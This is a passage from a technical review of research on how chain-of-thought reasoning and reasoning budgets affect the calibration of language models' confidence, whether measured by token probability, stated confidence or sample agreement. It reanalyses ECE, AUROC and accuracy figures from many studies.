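Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found the same uneven rise in text models, measuring confidence by answer-token probability, as Zhang and colleagues did. They gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Both of their prompts contained the same solved example, about a car's average speed, but one showed only the letter of the answer and the other showed the working first. When the models reasoned before answering, the probability of the chosen option rose for right answers and rose more for wrong ones.

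ECE worsened for five of the seven models, rising, for example, from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B. It improved for GPT-4o (0.13 to 0.11) and GPT-4o-mini (0.21 to 0.18). Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which both prompts led to the same option, so accuracy was identical for the two prompts. On those questions ECE worsened for all seven models, though only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues' claim that written explanations harm the calibration of token probabilities therefore holds up, but for the strongest models the gain in accuracy can hide the harm.

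*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured discrimination. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a chain-of-thought prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUROC of its token probabilities from 0.860 to 0.774. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 87.9% and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.702.

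They then tested eight hallucination-detection methods, which score how likely a model's output is to be false, on open questions and news summaries. Reasoning prompts lowered AUROC in 440 of 768 set-ups (57%), with modest differences between methods. AUROC fell in 64 of 96 set-ups for perplexity, a score based on token probabilities, and in 48 and 56 of 96 for two methods that compare several samples. The researchers name self-evaluation as the most vulnerable approach, but their breakdown by method omits the method in which the model rates its own certainty. Subtracting the declines for the other seven methods from the total leaves only 42 in 96 for that method.

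Specific phrases may contribute to the inflation. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning chains from nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and looked for phrases that predict a high probability for the chosen option. For R1-Distill-Qwen, these included "perhaps", "maybe" and "hmm", while "double check" predicted a lower probability. To test whether the phrases cause the high confidence, they instructed each model to avoid the five that most strongly predicted it. ECE fell for seven of the nine models.

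But telling the models to use those phrases, which should have worsened calibration if the phrases were the cause, also lowered ECE for five of the nine. The evidence that the phrases are correlated with poor calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause it. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that suppressing the phrases improves calibration without loss of performance, yet R1-Distill-Llama's accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 25.1%.

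### Stated confidence under reasoning

Yoon and colleagues found that slow thinking makes stated confidence more accurate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reach a less favorable conclusion by examining a model's internal activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, they found one direction that separates high from low stated confidence and another that separates questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity reached +0.26 when they asked the model only to rate its confidence, but −0.63 when they asked it to solve the problem and rate its confidence together. They call this the reasoning contamination effect.

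The name overstates what was measured. Miao and Ungar write that they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal would then come from the request to do two things at once, not from the reasoning itself. The two figures also come from different layers, and they describe alignment between directions, not calibration error. The result is a reason to try asking for confidence in a separate step. It doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who scored what the models stated.

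*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) more directly challenges the idea that self-doubt lowers confidence, though it concerns vision-language models. It reports confidence readings taken just before and just after each hesitation in a reasoning chain, and the second reading was not consistently lower. In one chain with six hesitations and a wrong final answer, the model still rated its confidence 9 out of 10. Yoon and colleagues' example, in which confidence fell when the model mentioned Pericles, may not be typical of all models.

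Stated confidence may also partly measure a model's readiness to stand by its answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose between showing that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models without a reasoning mode switched on, confidence stated on a ten-class scale predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The difference for token probability was only 0.02. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to stand by an answer, reasoning that weighs alternatives could make it better informed, while reasoning that argues for one side could simply raise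 it.

### How prompts and scores change the comparison

Even without reasoning, which confidence signal is better can depend on details of the procedure. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed each model's answer and stated confidence and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. They tested five models on four datasets, for 20 settings in total. After a bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, token probability reached 0.757. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, whether they judged by ECE or by AUROC.

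Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. In every study that compares a direct prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt, the instruction changes along with the reasoning, so some of the change in token probability could come from the instruction. Welch and colleagues' masking test avoids this problem because it changes only the chain.

Which confidence signal looks better also depends on the score used. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) used 842 questions to compare stated confidence, after calibration, with agreement among ten samples. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but it did so by staying near the models' average accuracy of 28%, much like the constant model described earlier. Agreement scored twice as high on discrimination (0.064 against 0.032) and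 had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

Ghosh and colleagues also found that two measures of stated confidence, a rating from 0 to 100 and a choice among five verbal labels, had a rank correlation of only 0.13 on the same questions. A finding about how reasoning affects confidence in one format may therefore not hold in another.

### Why agreement confidence improves in one study and worsens in another

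Nakkiran and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts worsen the calibration of agreement confidence, while Welch and colleagues found that reasoning improved it in all 16 pairs. These results are compatible because reasoning tends to lower agreement relative to accuracy in both studies, but the models differed in how agreement compared with accuracy before reasoning was added.

Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were already well calibrated when they answered directly, so the lower agreement left them underconfident. Instruction-tuned models that answer directly are often overconfident because they tend to give the same answer every time, even when it is wrong. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's majority answer from 38.5% to 48.0% and lowered its ECE from 0.528 to 0.336. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average agreement fell from about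 0.91 to about 0.82, so roughly half of the improvement in ECE came from better answers and half from less repetition.

Agreement between sampled answers can become a better-calibrated measure of confidence just because the model repeats the same answer less often, even if its answers don't improve. On OK-VQA, reasoning lowered the accuracy of the majority answer but improved the ECE of agreement for all four models.

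Nakkiran and colleagues' own instruction-tuned models provide the best check, because the questions and the measure stay the same. In the Qwen3 comparison described earlier, writing out the reasoning raised calibration error in the base models but lowered it in their instruction-tuned versions. The effect depends on the kind of model, not on whether the task uses images or text. Sampling settings may account for part of the repetition in Welch and colleagues' results, since some of their models sampled at temperatures below 1 and ignored unlikely tokens, but Qwen3-VL-8B sampled at a temperature of 1.

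More reasoning can make wrong answers more alike instead of scattering them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off on five text benchmarks, taking eight samples per question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with thinking on. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The pattern held when Althoubi kept only the questions that both modes often got wrong.

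With thinking on, agreement was also a slightly less reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger.

The baseline again explains much of the difference. The Qwen3 models evidently still wrote out some working with thinking off, since they scored at least 84% on MATH-500 and the length of their output was a good predictor of whether they were right. Althoubi therefore compares long chains with shorter ones, whereas Welch and colleagues compare working with bare answers. The loss is also small and uneven, as agreement did better without thinking on only three of the five benchmarks. Eight identical answers from a reasoning model are strong evidence on questions it usually gets right, but weaker evidence than they appear to be on hard ones.

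### Effect, cost and access for each signal

Agreement confidence takes much more computation with reasoning, because the model has to write a separate chain for every sample. Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning version wrote an average of 1,373 tokens of reasoning per MathVista question, or nearly 14,000 for ten samples.

| Signal | Effect of written reasoning | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Rises for right and wrong answers. ECE worsened in 13 of Welch and colleagues' 16 pairs, and ranking in all 16 | Almost nothing beyond the answer itself | Token probabilities, which many companies hide |
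| Stated confidence | Mixed. More accurate after slow thinking in most of Yoon and colleagues' tests, but sensitive to the format of the request | A few extra tokens, or a short second prompt | The model's text |
| Agreement confidence | Better calibrated in instruction-tuned models that would otherwise answer directly, but underconfident in base models on mathematics | One full chain per sample, often ten or more | The model's text, and a way to group answers that mean the same |

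## Does longer reasoning help or hurt?

Longer reasoning has no consistent effect on calibration. Researchers test this by raising the reasoning budget, which is either a limit on the number of tokens a model may use before it answers or an effort setting. Calibration tends to improve when the extra reasoning produces many more right answers, and to get worse when it produces only a few more. In several tests on newer models, calibration hardly changes.

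Published conclusions seem to conflict partly because they answer different questions. Some studies compare reasoning with answering at once, some compare long chains with short ones, and others test whether a reasoning prompt adds anything for a model that already reasons by default. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, compared slow thinking with straight-line reasoning, so their results don't show that twice as much slow thinking would be better still.

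### Reasoning compared with none

Most of the evidence on stated confidence favours some reasoning over none, including the test in which Yoon and colleagues removed a model's chain of thought.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an exception. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their confidence before and after solving each question. The later rating was often better, but on logic problems Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. If both ratings refer to the same answer, a difference in accuracy can't explain the change, and working through the problems made Claude's confidence less reliable.

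*TRAPSBench* (2026) tests models on questions about videos, including some that can't be answered from the video. With thinking switched on, one model declined the unanswerable questions 4 to 13 percentage points more often. The thinking version of another model declined them less often than the ordinary version. Reducing a third model's reasoning budget, but not to zero, barely changed its calibration.

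### Low, medium and high effort

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured the stated confidence of four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. All four were generally overconfident, with most of their ratings above 85%. The researchers could control reasoning length well enough to compare budgets only for o3-mini and Claude. They estimated how many tokens o3-mini used at its low, medium and high settings, and gave Claude matching budgets.

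The table shows how the average of the two models changed from low to high effort. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Up 10.8 points | Down 5.5 points |
| StrategyQA | Little change | Little change |
| SimpleQA | Up slightly | Up by much more than accuracy |
| Average of all five datasets | Up | Down |

On GPQA the models became better calibrated even though they probably became more confident. If they were overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence must have risen by

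$$10.8 - 5.5 = 5.3 \text{ points}$$

Accuracy rose faster. On SimpleQA, where every model got less than 40% right, more reasoning could improve accuracy only a little, but confidence kept rising. Rising confidence can therefore accompany better or worse calibration, depending on whether accuracy keeps up.

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". The results on SimpleQA fit this claim, but the average over all five datasets does not. The researchers also pooled the answers to support the claim. With more reasoning effort, a larger share of answers fell in the high-confidence bins, and answers given with 90% to 95% confidence were right less often. However, the models also failed more often to answer in the required format at higher effort, especially on GPQA, so the pooled answers may cover slightly different questions at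 each effort level.

### Confidence in answers that stay wrong

Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions the models got wrong at all three effort levels. On these, ECE rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This sounds like direct evidence that reasoning harms calibration, but among wrong answers accuracy is zero in every bin, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,|0 - \mathrm{conf}_m| = \text{average confidence}$$

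The result means o3-mini became 7 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong. That is bad for anyone relying on those answers, but it can't show that calibration got worse overall, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high ECE on the questions it gets wrong. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 70% and gets 70% of them right, its ECE is 0 on all questions and 0.70 on the wrong ones.

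Overall calibration can improve while confidence in the persistent errors rises. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right at low effort and 61 at high effort, with 39 wrong both times. Its average confidence in those 39 rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and stays at 0.90 on the other 61. Then

$$\text{overconfidence at low effort} = 0.861 - 0.50 = 0.361$$

$$\text{overconfidence at high effort} = 0.888 - 0.61 = 0.278$$

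The effect of this rise on discrimination depends on how confidence in the right answers changed. If it also rose by 7 points, the ranking of answers by confidence might be no worse than before. Mei and colleagues did not measure AUROC, so their results don't show whether discrimination got worse.

### Why extra reasoning might entrench an error

The poor results on SimpleQA agree with *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which studied factual questions. In one example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities at low reasoning effort and declined to answer. At higher effort it began unsure, grew more confident, and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias, and found that wrong final answers appeared earlier and recurred more often in longer reasoning. Longer reasoning has more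 room for repetition, though, so the recurrences alone are weak evidence of confirmation bias.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism it calls hypothesis lock-in, in which a model settles on an answer early, later text mostly supports that answer, and the growing consistency raises confidence without making the answer any more likely to be right. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence is very weak. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four prompts, ranging from no reasoning to heavy reasoning, and only 42% of all responses in the study were usable. The paper reports ECEs of 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015, from least to most reasoning, but gaps between average confidence and accuracy of 0.493, 0.249, 0.336 and 0.245. The two sets can't both be right, because ECE is never smaller than that gap. If the gaps are correct,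 the model was most overconfident without reasoning and least overconfident with the most reasoning. Accuracy also rose from 46% to 74%, so on many of the questions the model can't have been locked into its first answer.

Longer reasoning can also make a model more cautious. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on finding as many solutions as they could to questions with several correct ones. Models with short reasoning chains stayed highly confident even as the tasks got harder and they missed more solutions, while models with long chains became less confident. Giving models more time to reflect increased the share of solutions they found and reduced overconfidence. The need to keep searching after finding one answer may counteract lock-in, and questions with a single answer don't create that need.

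### Guessing how confident climate scientists were

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, conclude more bluntly that larger reasoning budgets consistently impair calibration. But they tested a different ability. They took sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid these labels and asked models to guess them.

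By overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues mean that the labels the model guessed were higher, on average, than the experts' labels. They did not ask how sure the model was of each guess, which is needed to measure its calibration. If a model says it is 42% sure of its "high" guesses and 42% of them match the experts' labels, it is perfectly calibrated on those guesses, even though most of them are wrong.

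They varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens on 300 statements.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64 to 192 | 45.0% at best |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

Accuracy rose, fell and recovered rather than declining consistently. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the early gain may be due to chance. The drop to 35.7% is larger, but that figure is the lowest across many budgets, and picking the lowest point will exaggerate any real dip.

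Reasoning had a clearer effect on the upward bias. Gemini's labels were on average 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of it. On a second task, judging how strongly experts believe that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the bias rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Brief reasoning seems to have made the model overrate the strength of scientific evidence even more. It might also make the model overrate its own answers, but the experiment didn't test that.

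With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model found the labels online. They built the dataset from public IPCC reports, which print the confidence label in brackets right after each sentence, so a search for the sentence could return the label with it. They have also published the labelled dataset online. We can therefore learn little from the score about whether evidence improves a model's judgement. A fairer test would block the IPCC reports and every copy of them, so that the model had to infer the label from the underlying research.

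### Forcing a model to continue

Researchers can also lengthen a reasoning chain with budget forcing, a method from *s1* (2025) that adds "Wait" when the model tries to finish. Podolak and Verma used this method, as did Yoon and colleagues, who applied it to their reasoning models on NonambigQA over several extra rounds and found no reliable improvement in the Brier score. Yoon and colleagues infer that calibration depends more on the quality of slow thinking than on its quantity.

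The result is evidence against the idea that any extra reasoning helps, but it doesn't show what a higher effort setting would do. A forced continuation starts after the model has already chosen an answer, while a higher setting can change the model's approach from the start. The effect may also depend on the task. In Podolak and Verma's test, stated confidence on mathematics predicted errors better as the reasoning grew longer. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025), which measured confidence by answer-token probability, reports that larger forced budgets help a model that may decline to answer when its confidence is low. That benefit could come from more right answers, a better ranking of answers by confidence, or both.

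*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) gives some support to the distinction between quality and quantity. Across its 15,282 reasoning chains from 15 models, training models to think made self-correction, hypothesis testing and admissions of uncertainty more common. Other behaviours were more closely tied to correct answers, and admissions of uncertainty often had no correlation with correctness or a negative one. But a model may well express more doubt because a question is hard, so the correlation doesn't show that expressing doubt is useless.

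### Effort settings on newer models

The most direct 2026 test is in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026). OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B graded students' answers in three datasets and stated its confidence in each grade. Each cell lists the results for low, medium and high reasoning effort.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 74.3, 75.1, 74.5 | 0.101, 0.093, 0.099 | 0.698, 0.690, 0.690 |
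| SciEntsBank | 79.1, 79.1, 79.1 | 0.085, 0.081, 0.085 | 0.660, 0.656, 0.663 |
| Beetle | 75.0, 74.2, 75.4 | 0.119, 0.125, 0.116 | 0.671, 0.660, 0.674 |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to any of the results, including accuracy, so this model may gain nothing from longer reasoning when grading. However, it did not show the overconfidence that Mei and colleagues saw when accuracy levelled off.

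*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that more reasoning helped the GPT-5 family only up to a point. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Because the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, the initial improvement might come more from higher accuracy than from better confidence estimates.

In two other tests, models gave a range instead of a single answer. A 95% interval is calibrated if it contains the true value 95% of the time. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests numerical forecasts, found that more reasoning effort generally brought models closer to that target, although GPT-5.1 gained little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant change when it pooled its reasoning models. Those models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending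 on the model and effort level.

In the second of these tests, the intervals got wider with more reasoning effort, but widening an interval helps little if its centre is far from the truth. On one set of health statistics, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. More reasoning evidently made the models express more uncertainty without correcting this kind of error.

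### Reasoning prompts for models that already reason

Mei and colleagues compared four prompts on their four reasoning models. The plain prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The chain-of-thought prompt also asked for step-by-step analysis, and the multi-step prompt asked for a confidence at every step. The top-K prompt asked for the five best guesses, with a confidence for each, before the final answer. None of the prompts contained solved examples.

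Averaged over the models, neither the chain-of-thought prompt nor the multi-step prompt clearly beat the plain one on accuracy or calibration. This is unsurprising, since the models would have reasoned anyway. The average for the top-K prompt is misleading because Claude became less accurate and less well calibrated, while the other three models had lower calibration error than with any other prompt and about the same accuracy.

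Mei and colleagues suggest that considering alternatives improved those three models' calibration, which would agree with the benefit Yoon and colleagues attribute to slow thinking. But spreading confidence over five guesses may just lower a model's confidence in its final answer. If the model is overconfident, that reduces ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

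Results from ordinary models are also evidence against a general benefit from longer reasoning. Yoon and colleagues tested a four-guess version on four of these models with two trivia datasets, and ECE rose for all eight combinations of model and dataset. A multi-step prompt lowered ECE for seven of the eight, mostly by small amounts.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would give one model the same questions at several reasoning budgets, starting from zero, and ask for its confidence in the same way each time. Researchers would have to set the length of the reasoning, because the length a model chooses can depend on its confidence. According to *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), Anthropic's models often write shorter chains when their confidence is high, while several open-weight models write longer ones. Comparing short and long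 chains whose length the model chose would therefore mix the effect of length with the effect of confidence.

Experiments on reasoning length would also need to count the tokens the model actually used. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) warns that a requested budget controls reasoning only loosely. In *s1*, when the prompt stated one of five different limits, the average chain ran between 7,108 and 8,263 tokens and did not rise steadily with the limit. Cutting the model off at the limit produced averages from 1,024 to 6,330 tokens.

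The experiment should separate the effect of quality from that of length by including some long chains that contain new alternatives and checks, and others of equal length that only restate earlier steps. If only the first kind improved calibration, length itself would not be the cause. The analysis should report ECE, AUROC, and the average confidence for right and wrong answers separately, and sort questions by a difficulty rating fixed in advance. Selecting questions that the model always gets wrong would repeat the problem in Mei and colleagues' comparison.

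The sample would have to be large. Suppose that moving from low to high effort turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The change in each question's overconfidence then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, ignoring changes in confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 in average overconfidence at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

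$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.32}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}000 \text{ questions}$$

With 47 questions, as in Hiremath and Hiremath's study, the smallest shift they could detect equally reliably would be about 0.13.

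## Is better calibration only a by-product of higher accuracy?

Better calibration is partly a by-product of higher accuracy. When reasoning makes a model right far more often, the extra right answers alone can account for the entire drop in ECE. But on mathematics and logic, reasoning usually also makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some comparisons calibration is better even at equal accuracy. On obscure facts and unanswerable questions, training a model to reason often makes its confidence a less reliable sign of whether it can answer correctly.

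### How extra right answers lower ECE

An overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same and it has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. As long as it is overconfident in every bin,

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{ECE} = \Delta\,\text{average confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}$$

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues provide a large real example in *Thinking Out Loud*. They compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, asking both for step-by-step reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. On the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, accuracy was 9.67% for the first model and 65.7% for the second, while ECE was 0.752 and 0.240. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was

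$$0.097 + 0.752 = 0.849 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.657 + 0.240 = 0.897$$

The reasoning model's ECE was 0.512 lower than the ordinary model's. The improvement came entirely from accuracy, which was 0.560 higher. Confidence was also slightly higher, by 0.048, which offset a little of that gain.

The table shows the same calculation for the study's four reasoning benchmarks. Each cell gives the values for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and Skywork-OR1-32B, in that order. Other developers made Skywork-OR1-32B by further training R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

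| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 9.7, 65.7, 51.3 | 0.752, 0.240, 0.183 | 0.849, 0.897, 0.696 | 0.695, 0.813, 0.928 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 39.4, 62.6, 63.6 | 0.411, 0.217, 0.174 | 0.805, 0.843, 0.810 | 0.603, 0.798, 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA (many graduate subjects) | 31.2, 48.1, 50.4 | 0.446, 0.352, 0.298 | 0.758, 0.833, 0.802 | 0.644, 0.659, 0.665 |
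| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 42.7, 73.3, 84.7 | 0.472, 0.152, 0.074 | 0.899, 0.885, 0.921 | 0.556, 0.777, 0.876 |

From the first model to the second, implied confidence rose on three benchmarks and fell by only 0.014 on the fourth, so higher accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement in ECE. The prompts may have helped keep the models' own confidence figures high, because each one included a sample reply with a confidence of 80%.

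On AIME, by contrast, the improvement in calibration from R1-Distill to Skywork can't be a by-product of higher accuracy, because accuracy fell by 14.4 points. That should have raised ECE to 0.384 if confidence had stayed the same. Instead, ECE fell to 0.183 because average confidence dropped by about 0.20.

Changing the prompt can also lower confidence without any reasoning training. When Zeng and colleagues asked for the model's confidence in a second turn, after it had answered, Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289. If it still solved about 10% of the problems, its average confidence was at most 0.39. R1-Distill's ECE with the same prompt was 0.193, so its lead shrank from 0.512 to 0.096. On the other three benchmarks, the second turn helped Qwen2.5-32B much less or not at all.

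Mei and colleagues found the same dependence on accuracy across their five datasets. Accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of their four models. They take this pattern as a sign that confidence is always high, but a correlation of −1 doesn't prove that confidence is constant. If confidence rises by half a point for every point of accuracy, ECE still falls linearly, but half as steeply as it would if confidence were constant, so measuring how much confidence responds to difficulty requires the slope.

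### Does AUROC avoid the problem?

AUROC doesn't rise automatically with accuracy, so its increase from 0.695 to 0.813 on AIME is a separate gain. That gain is uncertain because Qwen2.5-32B gave only 29 right answers in five runs through the problems, but AUROC rose more on GPQA Diamond and LiveBench. On SuperGPQA, accuracy rose by 17 points and AUROC by only 0.015.

Higher accuracy also explains an apparent decline that Zeng and colleagues report in how well confidence picks out errors. On AIME, a score called AUPRC-N fell from 0.959 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.753 for R1-Distill, the reasoning model. This score measures how many of the answers flagged as doubtful are really wrong, averaged over all cut-offs. Random flagging would score about 0.90 for Qwen2.5-32B, because 90% of its answers were wrong, but only about 0.34 for R1-Distill. Relative to chance, R1-Distill did much better.

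AUROC has a subtler link with accuracy. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) explains it with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology. Suppose a model must decide which of two kinds of sentence it has read. Its internal evidence varies from sentence to sentence, and d′ is the distance between its averages for the two kinds, measured in standard deviations. A model with a larger d′ makes fewer mistakes and has more information about which of its answers are wrong.

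The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an ideal observer, one whose confidence uses all its evidence. If the two kinds are equally common and the evidence is normally distributed, a d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.66, while a d′ of 3 gives 93% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.90. The second observer's AUROC is much higher even though both observers judge their own answers as well as their evidence allows.

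The proposed remedy is to calculate meta-d′, the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings, and divide it by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the available information. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-way tasks and found ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging the sentiment of film reviews than Mistral had when telling spoken from written sentences, but Mistral had the higher ratio.

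This correction suits two-way choices, so it can't settle the AIME case. For open questions, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much knowing an answer's token probability reduces the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Llama-3-8B's base model answered 47.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and its confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answered 62.7% correctly, and its confidence removed 15%. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship, but these results show that a more accurate model's confidence isn't always more informative.

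Across models, calibration doesn't simply follow accuracy either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but Claude Opus 4.5 was among the better calibrated models even though its accuracy was only 41%.

### Rating the same answer before and after solving

*Beyond Calibration* removed the confound by asking for confidence twice about the same answer, so accuracy is identical for both ratings. After GPT-5.4 had worked through the problem, its ECE fell from 0.483 to 0.286 on logic puzzles and from 0.381 to 0.315 on mathematics, but stayed at about 0.19 on trivia. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.108 and AUROC rose from 0.500 (chance) to 0.791. Claude's ratings on logic puzzles got worse, as noted in the discussion of reasoning length.

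*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), a larger study by the same author, used nine datasets. The clearest gains were again in mathematics, where the average ECE of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Kale suggests that working through a long problem reveals information that the question alone doesn't contain, whereas recalling a fact reveals less.

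The first study limited each reply to 450 tokens, which may explain some of the improvement. That is short for a hard mathematical problem, and a model shown its own unfinished solution has good reason to lower its confidence. The limit can't explain why Claude became more overconfident on logic puzzles. Rerunning the study without the limit would show how much of the benefit remains.

### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

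Michael and colleagues, who set their analysis plan before running the study, found that their 11 models were overconfident by 9 points on average, but that this depended heavily on difficulty. On logic problems from the law-school admission test, GPT-4o's average confidence was 85.6% but its accuracy was only 36.0%, so it was overconfident by about 50 points. o3 had a similar average confidence of 81.5% but was 96.5% accurate, which made it underconfident by 15 points.

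On an easy reading test, 10 of the 11 models were underconfident. When a model is underconfident, raising its accuracy but not its confidence widens the gap between the two. Claude Sonnet 4 got more of these questions right than GPT-4o (98.8% against 93.1%), yet its ECE was higher (0.17 against 0.15). A prompt that raises accuracy can therefore appear to improve calibration on a hard test and damage it on an easy one, even if the model is no better or worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

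Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal that varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, they built a test called LifeEval. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model then predicts their age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The score is the actual probability that the prediction falls within that range, based on US government life tables. The best possible predictions would average 56.8%.

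For predictions within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%. The table shows how the models differed. The "difficulty slope" is how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable score falls, so a model whose stated confidence never changes has a slope of about 1.

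| Models | Score (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE | Difficulty slope | Answers that clearly used life-table figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2 | 53.5 | 0.037 | 0.168 | 38.6 |
| Six chat models | 52.8 | 66.5 | 0.150 | 0.732 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 0.124 | 0.782 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5 | 53.1 | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.1 |
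| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.267 | 0.996 | 0.0 |

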